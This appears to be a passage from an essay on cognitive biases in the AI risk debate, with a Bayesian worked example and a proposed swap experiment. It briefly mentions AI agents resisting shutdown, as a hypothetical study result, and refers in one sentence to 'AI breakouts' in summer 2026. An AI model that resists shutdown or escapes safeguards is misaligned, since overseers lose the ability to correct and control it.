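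The psychologist Emily Pronin and her colleagues named this the bias blind spot. In their surveys, people tended to say they were less prone to a range of biases than the average American. Most people cannot be less biased than average, although any one of them might be.

Intelligence doesn't seem to reduce people's blind spot about their own biases. In 2012 Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich reported that students with higher scores on cognitive tests had a blind spot at least as large as other students', and often slightly larger. Students with a smaller blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases. Scientists can be overconfident too. Mahoney asked his referees how closely their ratings of the methods would agree, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They predicted 0.69 on average, and the actual figure was 0.03.

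This research should worry both sides of the AI dispute. Many advocates belong to a community that formed around essays on how to reason better, and many skeptics are professors who teach how to evaluate evidence. Knowing about biases may help them find faults in the other side's arguments but not in their own.

People can also overestimate how biased others are. MacCoun mentions surveys in which most scientists sponsored by tobacco companies acknowledged that smoking is addictive and causes lung cancer. He had not expected this, and adds that it does not excuse their conduct. But anyone who guessed these scientists' opinions from their funding would usually have been wrong. Skeptics may similarly misjudge what a researcher with a Coefficient Giving grant believes, as may advocates with an engineer at Meta.

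### When it is reasonable to doubt unwelcome evidence

More fundamentally, Baron and Jost objected that many of these experiments may not show bias at all. Other psychologists, including Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, have raised the same problem. If a thermometer in a comfortable living room reads 60°C, a sensible person concludes that the thermometer is broken. The person is judging the thermometer by its reading, but has good reason to, because everything else suggests that the room is not that hot.

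A numerical example shows how far this defense goes. Suppose that 80% of studies on some question are sound and reach the right answer 90% of the time. The other 20% are worthless and are right only half the time, and readers cannot tell which kind they have. A reader who has good grounds for thinking that a claim has only a 5% chance of being true then sees a study that supports it. The probability that a study is sound and supports the claim is

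0.8 × (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.112

and the probability that it is worthless and supports the claim is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The chance that this study is sound is therefore 0.112 / 0.212, or about 53%. The reader was right to lower it from 80%. Readers who started with other beliefs should reach different answers:

| Belief in the claim before the study | Chance that the study is sound, given that it supports the claim | Belief in the claim afterward |
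|---|---|---|
| 5% | 53% | 19% |
| 50% | 80% | 82% |
| 95% | 87% | 99% |

So two perfectly rational people can disagree about the quality of the same study, but both should become more confident in the claim. The study should multiply anyone's prior odds by about 4.6, which takes the doubtful reader from 5% to 19%. This reasoning does not justify dismissing the study and staying at 5%.

The defense also requires a well-founded starting belief. If the reader settled on 5% because they dislike the people who make the claim, that mistake will carry over into their conclusion. This matters for AI risk because few people have evidence strong enough to justify 95% confidence either way about a technology that does not exist yet. Someone who starts near 50% has little reason to trust one result more than its opposite.

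Ditto had anticipated the objection and left out experiments that measured only people's final opinions, keeping those that asked people to evaluate a particular study, policy or behavior. Ditto argues that people who judge evidence solely by whether it fits their beliefs could never discover that they were wrong. This is a convincing warning, but the example shows that a study's conclusion can be a useful clue to its quality when readers have little other information.

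The defense is much weaker when readers can examine the methods themselves. Mahoney's referees had a full description of the procedure, and eight children can't be divided into groups of three, whatever results a paper reports. A referee might reasonably look harder for mistakes in surprising papers, but will then find more mistakes in them even if they contain no more than other papers, and should allow for this before calling them worse.

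Logic puzzles avoid the difficulty. A syllogism is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, even when the conclusion is false, so prior beliefs about the conclusion can't justify judging its validity differently. Yet Stanovich's Quillette essay *The Bias That Divides Us* (2020) reports that liberals find it easier than conservatives to recognize a valid argument that marijuana should be legal, and that conservatives find it easier to recognize a valid argument that nobody may end the life of a fetus.

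People may also need different amounts of evidence before they act. MacCoun gives a formula for the probability at which someone should accept a claim:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed danger)

The threshold is 10% if missing a real danger would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, and 90% if the reverse is true. An advocate and an accelerationist could therefore agree that a study is well designed and that the danger it describes has a 40% chance of being real, yet disagree about whether to slow AI down. But their different thresholds don't justify rating the same methods differently.

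The same event can push reasonable people further apart. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) analyzes cases in which two people see the same data and become more confident in opposite conclusions, without either making a mistake. MacCoun reports that in a 1991 study by Plous, opponents of nuclear power felt less safe after a nuclear breakdown that had not caused a catastrophe, while supporters felt safer. Opponents may have noticed that the equipment failed, and supporters that the backup worked. People could react to the AI breakouts of summer 2026 in the same way, and both reactions might be reasonable if the two sides had different evidence about how well the remaining safeguards work. If they had the same evidence, at least one side was probably seeing what it expected to see.

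*The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a published lecture, warns that researchers have exaggerated the evidence for harmful biases, often by relying on artificial experiments. MacCoun notes that biased ratings are hard to reproduce among people with moderate views. The results on biased ratings may therefore apply better to people who argue about AI risk every day than to those who have only read a few articles about it.

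### A swap experiment for AI risk

Researchers seem to have done almost no experiments of this kind on AI risk, even in 2025 and 2026. Hoes and Gilardi varied which dangers people read about, and Field varied whether researchers read a short warning. Neither study kept the source the same while reversing its conclusion, so neither can show whether people trust a source more when it agrees with them.

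Researchers could settle this with the methods of Kahan and Mahoney. They would recruit advocates, skeptics from all three camps, and people with no strong opinion, then show each person one version of the same material.

| What stays the same | What the researchers reverse | Sign of a double standard |
|---|---|---|
| A scientist's résumé | Whether the scientist thinks people could lose control of AI | Readers call the scientist an expert only when they agree |
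| A disclosure of who funded a report | Whether the report is alarming or reassuring | Readers object to the funding only when they dislike the report |
| The methods of a test of AI agents, including one planted error | Whether the agents resisted being shut down | Readers notice the error mainly when the result is unwelcome |
| An author's complaint that experts refuse to listen | Whether the experts are said to be complacent or alarmist | Readers see a brave dissenter in one version and a crank in the other |

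The funding test would need two funders with opposite interests, such as an AI company and a foundation that supports only work on extinction risk. If the company were the only funder, readers could reasonably be more suspicious of a reassuring report than an alarming one, because the company has more obvious reasons to pay for reassurance. With both funders, someone who discounts the company's reassuring report should also discount the foundation's alarming one, unless they can explain why one funder has more influence over its researchers.

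To address the rational-prior objection, the researchers could ask people how likely AI agents are to resist being shut down, both a week before they read the study and again afterward. In the numerical example, every reader's odds should change by the same factor. If advocates' odds rise ninefold after an alarming result but barely fall after an equally strong reassuring one, their starting beliefs cannot explain the difference. The same applies to skeptics who show the reverse pattern. The researchers should also present both results as positive findings, such as "the agents resisted" and "the agents cooperated", because people tend to favor studies that find something.

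An experiment could fairly easily detect a bias of the average size in the 51 political experiments, with about 64 people reading each version. Comparing the two sides' biases would take many more people. If one side's bias were half a standard deviation and the other's a quarter, researchers would need about 500 people in each of four groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few specialists may agree to take part, as in Field's survey, so an experiment on them might show that both sides are biased without showing which is more biased. Many specialists also know about these experiments and might guess the purpose. Mahoney avoided this by telling his referees that the manuscript was a real submission, and some of them resented the deception when they found out.

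People can try a simpler version on themselves. According to MacCoun, Lord and colleagues found in 1985 that people stayed biased when told to be unbiased, but not when asked how they would have rated the same study if it had reached the opposite result. Someone who suspects that Jacob Coxon's resignation was a publicity campaign, or who thinks it obviously wasn't, can imagine that he had left Anthropic to accuse it of exaggerating the danger, and that accelerationists with rich backers had shared his posts within minutes.
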